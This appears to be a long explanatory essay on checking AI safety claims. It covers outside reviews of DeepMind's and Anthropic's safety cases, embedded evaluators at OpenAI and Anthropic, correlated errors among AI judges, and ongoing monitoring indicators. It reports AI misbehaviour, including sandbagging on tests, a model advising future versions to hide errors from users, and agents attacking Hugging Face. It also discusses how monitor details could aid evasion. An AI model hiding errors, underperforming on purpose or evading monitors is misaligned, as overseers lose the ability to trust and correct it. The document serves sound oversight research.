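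## What outside reviewers can check

Internal auditors and committee members get their salaries from the developer they check. Outside reviewers usually don't, so they have less reason to hope that the coding agent passes. But they can examine only what the developer publishes or agrees to show them, which limits the mistakes they can find.

### Reviewing a published safety case

The six people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro worked almost entirely from public documents. DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that the group would not settle on one person's opinion. Later, one reviewer examined the branch of the argument about what an AI needs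 to cause severe harm, and another examined the branch about whether Gemini has it. Both looked for defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument) in every step, then criticised each other's work.

The team followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. This helps counter the authors' confirmation bias, although people who set out to find faults may overrate the ones they find.

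Together, the reviewers noticed many of the problems on their first reading, and those with more experience of AI testing and safety assurance spotted more. If they had been in close contact with DeepMind, they could have sent the document back then and asked for the missing material. Instead, they spent much of their time writing what they thought DeepMind should have supplied, such as a description of the system and a list of routes to harm.

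The reviewers could not tell what the safety case was for. They each suggested possible purposes, 14 in all, including supporting a deployment decision, setting an industry standard and heading off regulation. Gemini's model card (the summary published with the model) cited the safety case, but DeepMind's later safety framework described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers decided to judge the document as if a deployment decision depended on it. If DeepMind meant it as research, some of their complaints, such as the lack of a formal hazard log, are less serious. They conceded that the gaps reflected the state of the field and praised DeepMind for setting out its argument so openly.

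DeepMind's claim was also unclear. In its diagram, DeepMind claimed that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but in the abstract it wrote "almost certainly incapable". The claim in the diagram covers severe harm of any kind, while most of the text is about scheming, so a reader can't tell whether the claim covers an honest mistake by the model or a person who misuses a scheming model. DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers replied that until society does, the developer has to say what its safety case covers.

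An outsider can also check whether the cited evidence exists and supports the premise. DeepMind listed "threat modelling and examples" as its support for the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found no worked examples or case studies, only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. For the premise about situational awareness, DeepMind cited expert consensus. The reviewers read the sources and thought they showed at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

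In both the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures, which the reviewers give as counterexamples to the premise about oversight, the ordinary checks let a harmful change through. DeepMind could object that these were accidents, whereas its argument is about deliberate sabotage, but the checks might well have let through the same change if someone had made it on purpose. Stealth would matter more to an AI that had to stay hidden afterwards than to one that needed to succeed only once, which may not care whether anyone later works out what it did.

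The reviewers then rated how strongly DeepMind's test results supported its claims. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. Their ratings for situational awareness followed the same pattern. They gave the ratings in words because the tests overlapped and any probabilities would have been highly subjective. Two of the reviewers had worked through the confirmation measures from Assurance 2.0, and valued the exercise more than its outputs. That verdict is fairly credible, since Robin Bloomfield, who helped to invent the method, co-wrote *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. His role is also a reason to discount the paper's general praise for Assurance 2.0.

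Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment. In the first, they argued that DeepMind had not ruled out that the model deliberately underperformed on the tests. In the second, they disputed the comparison between AI systems and employees, because an AI can work faster than people can review, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. In the third, they objected that DeepMind tested the product but offered no assurance about the organisation around it. Such assurance would be required in aviation and nuclear power.

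Even after this work, the reviewers had to take the test scores on trust, and they could not check how DeepMind's oversight worked in practice. For the coding agent, a reviewer in their position could see from the document that the alert and the response together are too slow to prevent the damage, but she could not discover that one tool sends no logs.

The reviewers recommend that developers with good reasons to withhold evidence at least say that it exists and which part of the argument relies on it. Trusted outsiders could then read the evidence under controlled conditions.

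### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR worked much more closely with Anthropic. When it examined the sabotage reports of 2025 and 2026, it had drafts of the internal reviews, so it could see what Anthropic's own critics had objected to, including in material the public would never read. The DeepMind reviewers had no comparable way to find out whether unfavourable evidence had been left out.

METR reviewed the pilot report while Anthropic could still revise it, but DeepMind's reviewers reviewed a finished paper, so their criticism could improve only later versions.

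METR also disagreed with Anthropic in 2026 over the company's evidence about automated research, which is some reason to doubt that METR is too friendly to Anthropic.

But close contact with a company only helps a reviewer learn what the company already knows about itself. For a time, Anthropic didn't know that its contractors' chats ran without biological-weapons filters. A reviewer who relied on the company's account of its safeguards during that time would have repeated the mistake, even if the staff were candid. To find the gap, she would have needed to test the filters herself or look at the logs.

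### Evaluators inside the company

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a developer, with access to its internal systems and staff. Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every frontier developer give these evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and assess whether its models are aligned.

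Apollo Research made the technical argument for this later that month in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers had often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then a model might already have caused harm, as in the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and testing the model can't reveal those. Finally, a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

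Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but its reasoning doesn't depend on trusting Apollo. OpenAI scanned its training runs and found that it had accidentally graded models' reasoning. It also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began to leave instructions advising future versions of itself to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Someone who tested only the finished model might never have seen those instructions.

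On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. It said access would help the assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI chooses which employees it may interview |
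| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

METR will set its own priorities within its one training run and can change its experiments as it learns more. Transluce will have six weeks from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will read raw chains of thought, safety case documents and a large number of transcripts. They can ask for more material, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

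These terms are better for readers than the earlier ones. In 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, that outsiders could publish freely only if they tested a model after its release. They needed OpenAI's approval to publish results from testing before release, and OpenAI had the final say over what appeared in its system cards, the safety reports published with its models (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025).

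### What readers can conclude from Apollo's reports

Apollo's team of six will publish two reports on its four months at OpenAI, one on the incentives that training creates and one on tests, internal use and whether anyone could detect subversion. If Apollo reports in the second that it found no attempts at subversion during internal use, how reassuring that is will depend on the terms of its work at OpenAI.

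Apollo's access covers agreed claims, particular models and particular periods. According to UA.News, it includes relevant code, data, the results of training runs and the ability to question intermediate versions of a model. A good result would therefore apply only to those models in those periods. If OpenAI then changed the monitor or started using a new model, a reader would need a separate reason to think the result still held.

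OpenAI may also withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold something merely because it looks bad. A report of no attempts would therefore mean only that Apollo found none in the records it received. The missing records might hardly matter if they came from one obscure tool, but if they came from the agents with the most access, the result would provide little evidence about the greatest danger.

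OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates. Interviews with people chosen this way can reveal a problem, but they are poor evidence that there isn't one. Suppose 3 of the 40 people who work on monitoring know about the missing logs. If Apollo interviewed 8 of the 40 at random, it would have about a 50% chance of interviewing at least one of the three. If OpenAI offered the 8 most senior people and only junior engineers knew, the chance would be zero, even though nobody had tried to hide anything. OpenAI could remove much of this doubt by letting Apollo draw some of the names at random.

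OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Readers would then be in the position of Hardwig's person B, who has no evidence for a claim but has reasons to trust the person who does. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to assess them. Readers can then tell whether Apollo's confidence in a finding depends mainly on removed evidence, in which case they are relying on its judgement, or whether the removed passage described only a minor example and they can still assess most of the argument themselves.

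A stricter rule applies to conversations with employees. Apollo can publish information from them only if OpenAI provides an *attestation*, a formal statement that the information is true, or if Apollo can establish it independently. In the coding-agent case, the junior engineer might tell an evaluator about the missing logs. The evaluator could run a command through the tool, see that no log arrives and publish that finding without an attestation. But if the engineer said that her manager had known for months, there might be no record to check, and the evaluator could then publish the claim only if the developer attested to it.

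Attestation has a real benefit. Employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, and a company that formally confirms a fact can later be held to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, according to the terms that thezvi quotes. Readers then have to decide what the refusal means. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance of a serious problem. They expect OpenAI to refuse 60% of the time if the problem is real, and 20% of the time if it isn't, because some harmless facts are also secret. After a refusal, the chance of a problem rises to

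(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%

If OpenAI refused every request as a matter of policy, readers would learn nothing from a refusal, and the chance would stay at 10%. Apollo could help by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI gave.

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. Such explanations keep readers from mistaking a narrow investigation for a broad one, but they don't show what a broader investigation would have found.

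### Money and other business

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Accenture, a large consulting company. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. The evaluators would be able to follow how Anthropic made decisions about its models, which is not the main task of any of OpenAI's four assessors.

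Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it thinks that in the long run the money should come from governments or a shared fund, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture has other reasons to keep Anthropic happy. In 2025 the two companies agreed to train 30,000 people to use Claude so that Accenture could help clients adopt it. Accenture also sells a security product that runs on Claude, and it expected its business with AI partners such as Anthropic and OpenAI to more than double in a year, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reported.

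On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They said that, at a minimum, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and evaluators should not accept any payment that depends on what they find. Accenture doesn't meet the condition on other business. A developer could still pay evaluators a fixed fee under the letter's rule on payment.

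Finance offers a precedent for the researchers' standard. Listed companies pay their own auditors, but an American law passed in 2002, after Enron collapsed, bars those auditors from also selling them many kinds of consulting services. Lawmakers worried that an auditor who earned large consulting fees would hesitate to upset the client.

Transluce and its staff are taking no payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing, equipment and workspace. METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, and it was in talks with Anthropic about embedded work that METR would fund itself. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has nevertheless questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Refusing payment does not remove such ties, but banning all personal connections would leave few qualified evaluators, because people who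 understand frontier models well have often worked together. It would be more practical to publish the connections and keep evaluators from reviewing the work of close colleagues. OpenAI's protocols, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

Goodfire's position is less clear. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down such an offer shows some independence, but Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, which looks more like consulting than auditing. That work may make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less evidence of their safety than an audit would.

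For the public to learn about a problem, an evaluator has to find it, which depends on access, and then report it, which depends on independence. Suppose a consulting firm with wide access finds 80% of a certain type of problem but reports only half of what it finds because it wants to keep a client. The public learns of 40% of these problems. A non-profit with narrow access might find 40% and report 95% of those, so the public learns of 38%. These figures are invented, but they show why neither wide access nor independent funding is enough. If both evaluators worked at the same developer and their successes were independent, at least one would report the problem 63% of the time, so developers have good reason to use several evaluators with different funding. Anthropic says it will appoint others, and its agreement with Accenture is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast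 on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

### Did OpenAI provide what it promised?

After Amodei's essay, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give embedded evaluators employee-level access. In his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the November agreements do not fulfil that pledge because they are short pilots, the assessors can't read employees' Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can meet. He also pointed out that none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He still welcomed the agreements because OpenAI had chosen credible partners for useful investigations.

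He is right about access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and it has no obvious reason to understate it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she said, in an article copied on HeadTopics. The lack of Slack access could matter as much, because people often mention a broken tool to a colleague long before anyone writes a report about it.

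The three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed in October also saw the programme as a retreat. Mikita Balesni wrote that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He said he asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" and nobody had a good answer. He has a dispute with OpenAI, but his account fits the published terms.

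OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen these relationships. Anthropic had also said that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report. The lack of standards explains why the details are unsettled, but "employee-level access" is clear enough for readers to compare with the access the assessors received. A follow-on assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027 with broader access, will be a better test of OpenAI's intentions. METR and OpenAI were still negotiating a wider study of the company's monitors.

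Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) went further, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so the magazine is not a neutral critic. The article's standard is also hard to meet in full, since no company can let an outsider copy anything she likes. But the article is right that the party under review shouldn't settle every disagreement alone. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly.

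The same article describes how little time outsiders had to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Two people from METR and one from another non-profit first had two days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. There was far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They would have needed more days to read more of it themselves, and editorial freedom could not make up for that lack of time.

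### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have some good reasons to limit outsiders' access. A report that explained exactly which actions a monitor misses would help anyone who wanted to evade the monitor, and future models might learn from the report too. Details of training methods are valuable to competitors. An evaluator who works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another without meaning to, and Accenture plans to work with other AI companies.

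These reasons justify secrecy from the public better than secrecy from the evaluator. An evaluator who has passed a security check and works on the company's own machines can read a sensitive file without taking it away. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce partly follows this principle. The public will see a redacted report without results on internal-only models, while the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive everything. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its testers, the committee would know and could act. Readers would have to trust the committee, which is part of the company it oversees.

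Evaluators need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that knows the questions can prepare its model for them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a method that lets an outsider test one of Google's models without revealing the test. Staff at Google DeepMind write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and they expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. The method suits questions about a model's abilities, but it would not help an evaluator investigate staff conduct, such as whether a manager ignored an email.

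### Standards, pledges and laws

Outside reviews would be easier to compare if evaluators described their access in the same way. Transluce will document its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched a group called AVERI in January 2026. Its founding framework, *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposes four levels of assurance, according to MINT Research. A scale like this would distinguish a six-week review of selected tests from a year of unrestricted access, both of which a developer can now call "independent".

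A scale doesn't oblige anyone to seek a high level. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". Six technology companies signed the voluntary accord in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. thezvi thinks the November agreements plausibly meet OpenAI's commitments under the accord but fall short of Altman's pledge. If so, a developer can honour the accord without letting any outsider see what an employee sees.

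California's SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments of catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require the developer to use any. A stronger rule would state what the auditor must be able to see and who appoints her, and would give her the right to report a refusal. The coding agent's auditor could then choose which tools to test and which engineers to interview, and could tell the board, and if necessary a regulator, when the developer refused a request.

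## AI systems as producers and checkers of evidence

Even with full access to the coding agent's records, an auditor would have more logs and transcripts than she could read. Developers and their reviewers increasingly use AI models to read them. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for instance, left much of their analysis to AI agents. But a model's conclusions are also evidence, and somebody has to judge how reliable they are.

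### Where models already do the work

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* An automated monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out. A second system reads the transcripts afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and passes about 50 of the most urgent to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two per thousand transcripts, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million.

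Models also produce evidence. In one week of July, about 12% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI-driven research went to safety work. At OpenAI, AI graders score a model's attempts during training, and the company's September guidelines recommend both automated and manual review of training data. Models can repeat other people's analyses too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

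Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research Claude does. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records, such as Slack messages, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By these ratings, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

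If Claude overrates its own contribution, the index is too high. If Anthropic changed the rating model between February and August, that change could account for some of the increase. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

METR has since examined the same subject with access to extensive private data. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence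 METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Models as reviewers of safety cases

A safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could help review such material. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash structured text versions of four published cases in goal structuring notation. Two covered driving systems, one a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief, and one the security of a messaging server.

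Each model reviewed each case against four criteria: whether a reader could follow the argument, whether its structure was correct, whether it was clear and complete, and whether its premises were enough to support the conclusion. With three styles of prompt and five repeats, this produced 960 reviews. One of the co-authors rated every review for how informative, coherent and useful it was, from 1 (best) to 5. DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging about 2 when the prompt included step-by-step instructions and a worked example, and about 3 with neither.

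The pump's safety case contained an unsupported claim that the designers had dealt with the danger of giving a patient too much of the drug. DeepSeek-R1 flagged the missing support and suggested suitable evidence, such as test results. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged it too, but wrongly added that a second claim, about giving too little, also had no support. The two claims had the same label, which seems to have caused the error. None of the four models reliably found every duplicate label or every unsupported claim, although a simple program could list both.

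Yu and colleagues could make only a limited comparison with human judgement, because they had no agreed list of the flaws in each case and nobody reviewed the same cases in parallel. The co-author's ratings can show that a review was clear and sensible, but not what share of the flaws it found or whether a person would have found more. Yu and colleagues concluded that models could assist human reviewers but not replace them.

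The models also graded the safety cases. Their average grades were similar, but on individual cases their grades matched about as often as they would have by chance. Two reviewers can disagree about a grade and still overlook the same gap, so this low agreement doesn't make the models independent reviewers. All four had broadly similar strengths and weaknesses.

Today's models are much stronger and would probably do better. Two papers deal with related tasks. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) is about automatically judging the doubts that models raise. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) warns that reviewers may find it hard to tell whether a person or a model wrote a case. Reviewers need to know this because a model that reviews another model's argument may share its mistakes.

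### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes, using answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

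Pairs of models shared more errors when both came from the same company. More accurate pairs also shared more errors, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. A model judging others without an answer key tended to overrate those weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

Random guessing is too low a baseline for how often models agree on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to both people and models. A mistake in the answer key would also make two correct models look as if they shared an error. But neither problem easily explains why models from the same company agree more than models from different companies.

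Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for the fact that accurate models often agree anyway. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. A simple measure of similarity is therefore

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

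If the two models actually agree on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gave to each option.

In one study, nine models judged the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because similar models were also more accurate, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test. Across 130 models, mistakes became more alike as ability increased, though the study doesn't establish why.

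More recent studies have found the same pattern. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. This is closer to reviewing an argument than answering exam questions is. Kohli used a standard formula to estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

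Here *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time, and the panel was barely more accurate than its best member.

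Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible. But the human annotators' votes scored 5.8 on the same measure, so their mistakes overlapped less than the models' did.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Two models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be, so when one was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time instead of about 8%. The three models' votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes.

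None of these studies used safety cases, so their numbers may not apply to the coding agent. The studies are still a good reason not to count agreement among three models as three separate checks.

### When the agent helps to check itself

AI systems can share errors to varying degrees. A developer has a different problem when it relies on a model whose reliability the safety case is supposed to establish. This would happen if the coding agent's testers had 50,000 transcripts and asked the agent itself to read them.

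1. The agent reports that it never held back on a test, so the testers conclude that its scores reflect its real abilities.
2. The testers trust this report because the agent did well when they tested it on reading transcripts.
3. That test is good evidence only if the agent's results on tests are a reliable guide to what it does elsewhere, which is what the testers were trying to establish in the first place.

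An unreliable agent could have produced the same report, so the report adds very little evidence. This can be true of every premise in the case.

| Premise | What the agent might do | Evidence that doesn't depend on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The list of hazards is complete enough | Draft the list and look for gaps | Past incidents, and suggestions from other teams |
| The tests bring out the model's real abilities | Read transcripts and rate results | People's ratings of a random sample |
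| The model tested is the model used | Compare version records | A program that compares the two files |
| Monitoring catches dangerous actions in time | Decide which planted attacks the monitor caught | The team's own list of attacks, matched against the alerts |
| Incident response works | Write up the drill | The recorded time at which the agent stopped |

If the agent supplies the evidence for all five premises, one weakness in the agent can undermine all of them. Five teams would still sign five reports, and the approver might think she had five separate sources.

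Using a different model to check the evidence helps only if the developer has separate grounds for trusting that model. If the agent's predecessor reads the transcripts, the developer needs to know who checked the predecessor and whether the agent learned from the predecessor's outputs. The checking has to end with a person or system that has examined the evidence directly, as in Hardwig's chain of people who rely on one another.

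The developer can still use the agent to look for problems. If the agent reports that the configuration tool sends no logs, an engineer can check by running a command through the tool, without having to trust the agent. But if the agent reports that every tool sends its logs, she would have to repeat the whole search to confirm it. The developer can therefore safely let the agent add doubts to the list, but should not let it close them.

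### Making AI review more reliable

Using models from several companies may not reduce shared errors much. Hossain and colleagues found that errors correlated about as strongly between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three of Google's models (0.40). The correlation between leading models and small, freely available ones was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel's effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. However, a majority vote of the three leading models from different companies was slightly more accurate (93.3%) than one of this mixed panel (91.5%). A weaker model is more useful when a single objection is enough to start an investigation, as long as people have time to deal with the false alarms.

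Switching to another kind of AI judge may not avoid the first judge's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, specialised judges and found that both kinds made many of the same errors. Its data could not show whether these shared errors came from similar training, unclear scoring rules or disagreement among the human raters.

Planting known flaws in a safety case can show whether AI reviewers miss the same ones, just as it can with people. Suppose a developer adds 60 flaws to an old safety case, such as a wrong version number, a missing side warrant or a source that doesn't support the claim. Model A misses 12 of them. Model B, from another company, misses 15, including ten of the 12 that A missed, so adding B catches only two more flaws. A human reviewer who misses 20 flaws overall but catches eight of those ten would be a much more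 useful addition to A than B is.

A test of whether a reviewing model catches planted flaws needs sound passages too, because a reviewer that objects to everything will catch every flaw. People should write at least some of the flaws, since a model may tend to invent the kinds it can already recognise. The developer has to keep the answers out of training data and repeat the test when it changes the reviewing model. A small test set can also mislead, because a model that catches all 30 planted flaws of one kind might still miss nearly one in ten flaws of that kind in later reviews.

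Hossain and colleagues used sets of 100 examples with trusted answers to choose how to combine the judges' votes. Their method chose a simple majority on each of eight collections of factual claims, so a known-answer test may be more useful for identifying which reviewers to trust than for designing a clever voting rule.

Planted flaws tend to sit in one place, so a model could find all of them and still miss a hazard like the one on the Nimrod, which came from two systems that each worked as designed.

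People can look for unforeseen mistakes by reading a random sample of transcripts, which has to include some that the AI reviewer passed as harmless. The 50 or so urgent cases that Anthropic's staff see each week can reveal false alarms, but not what the system failed to flag. A random sample mainly reveals common failures. Even if 300 unflagged transcripts contained no problems, up to about 1% of the rest could still have them, which is 500,000 out of 50 million. Readers should record their own verdicts before they see the AI reviewer's, or they may just agree with it.

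According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. A company in that position will be tempted to shorten human review, even though it may be the only check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

Ordinary software can take over some of this work. A program can confirm that the agent's files match the tested version, that every command has an entry in the monitor's records, and that a percentage follows from the data. It gives the same answer whichever model runs it, so its evidence doesn't depend on a model's judgement. If a model wrote the program, an engineer can read it and test it on examples with known results, which is much easier than checking 50,000 transcripts.

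Programs can check only what someone has defined precisely. A program can calculate the monitor's catch rate, but a person has to decide whether crashed runs count as misses.

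## Keeping an approval valid after the decision

Software can compare the coding agent's files with the tested version every day, but reviewers usually read the safety case only once, before the approver signs. Her approval lasts three months, during which the developer may retrain the agent, connect it to new tools or give it to more teams. Outside conditions may also change, for example if somebody publishes a new way to trick coding agents. The approval may then no longer be justified, even though everyone was right on the day of the decision.

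The person who notices a change may not know that a premise depends on it. Suppose the configuration tool now sends its records within a minute, and an engineer looking for savings sets it to send them in batches again. She has never read the safety case, so she doesn't know that this breaks the monitoring premise. Information about changes also fails to pass between organisations, as when the FAA certified the 737 MAX without a full description of its new software. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, or from a change to a system that doesn't look relevant to security.

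### Indicators, limits and owners

In 2024, Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed *dynamic safety cases* for frontier AI, in which the developer keeps measuring whether the case's premises hold and revises the case when they don't. The same year, Buhl and colleagues listed when and how to update a safety case after deployment as an open research question. According to *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), engineers of self-driving cars and other autonomous systems had already worked on this question under several names. The paper cites an earlier survey, co-written by Cârlan, on the need to identify precisely which parts of an argument a change affects.

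The main tool is the *safety performance indicator*. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Zacchi, 2026) describes it as a measurement attached to a claim in the safety case and compared with a threshold. For each premise, the developer chooses an indicator, sets a threshold, names an owner and suspends the approval if the indicator crosses the threshold. Two of the coding agent's premises might look like this.

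| | The model tested is the model used | Monitoring catches dangerous actions in time |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Every hour, a program compares the agent's files, instructions and tools with the tested version | Every week, staff send 100 harmless imitations of dangerous commands, spread across all the agent's tools |
| Limit | Any difference | The engineer on duty fails to recognise more than 10 within ten minutes, or any tool sends no records |
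| Owner | Head of release engineering | Head of monitoring |
| If the indicator passes the limit | The program cuts off the agent's access at once | The engineer on duty suspends the agent |
| Who can restore access | The approver, once the testers have repeated the affected tests | The approver, once someone outside the monitoring team has repeated the trial |

The limit of 10 misses a week is a compromise, because a lower limit would reveal faults sooner but cause more needless suspensions. If monitoring works as promised, it misses about 5 of the 100 imitations in an average week. Chance alone pushes the number above 10 in about 1% of weeks, which gives a 14% chance of at least one needless suspension in three months. If the true catch rate falls to 85%, misses exceed the limit in 90% of weeks. If it falls only to 90%, they exceed the limit in 42% of weeks, so the fault could easily go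 undetected for a few weeks.

Staff have to send imitations through every tool because an indicator based only on the monitor's records would look perfect if a tool sent no records.

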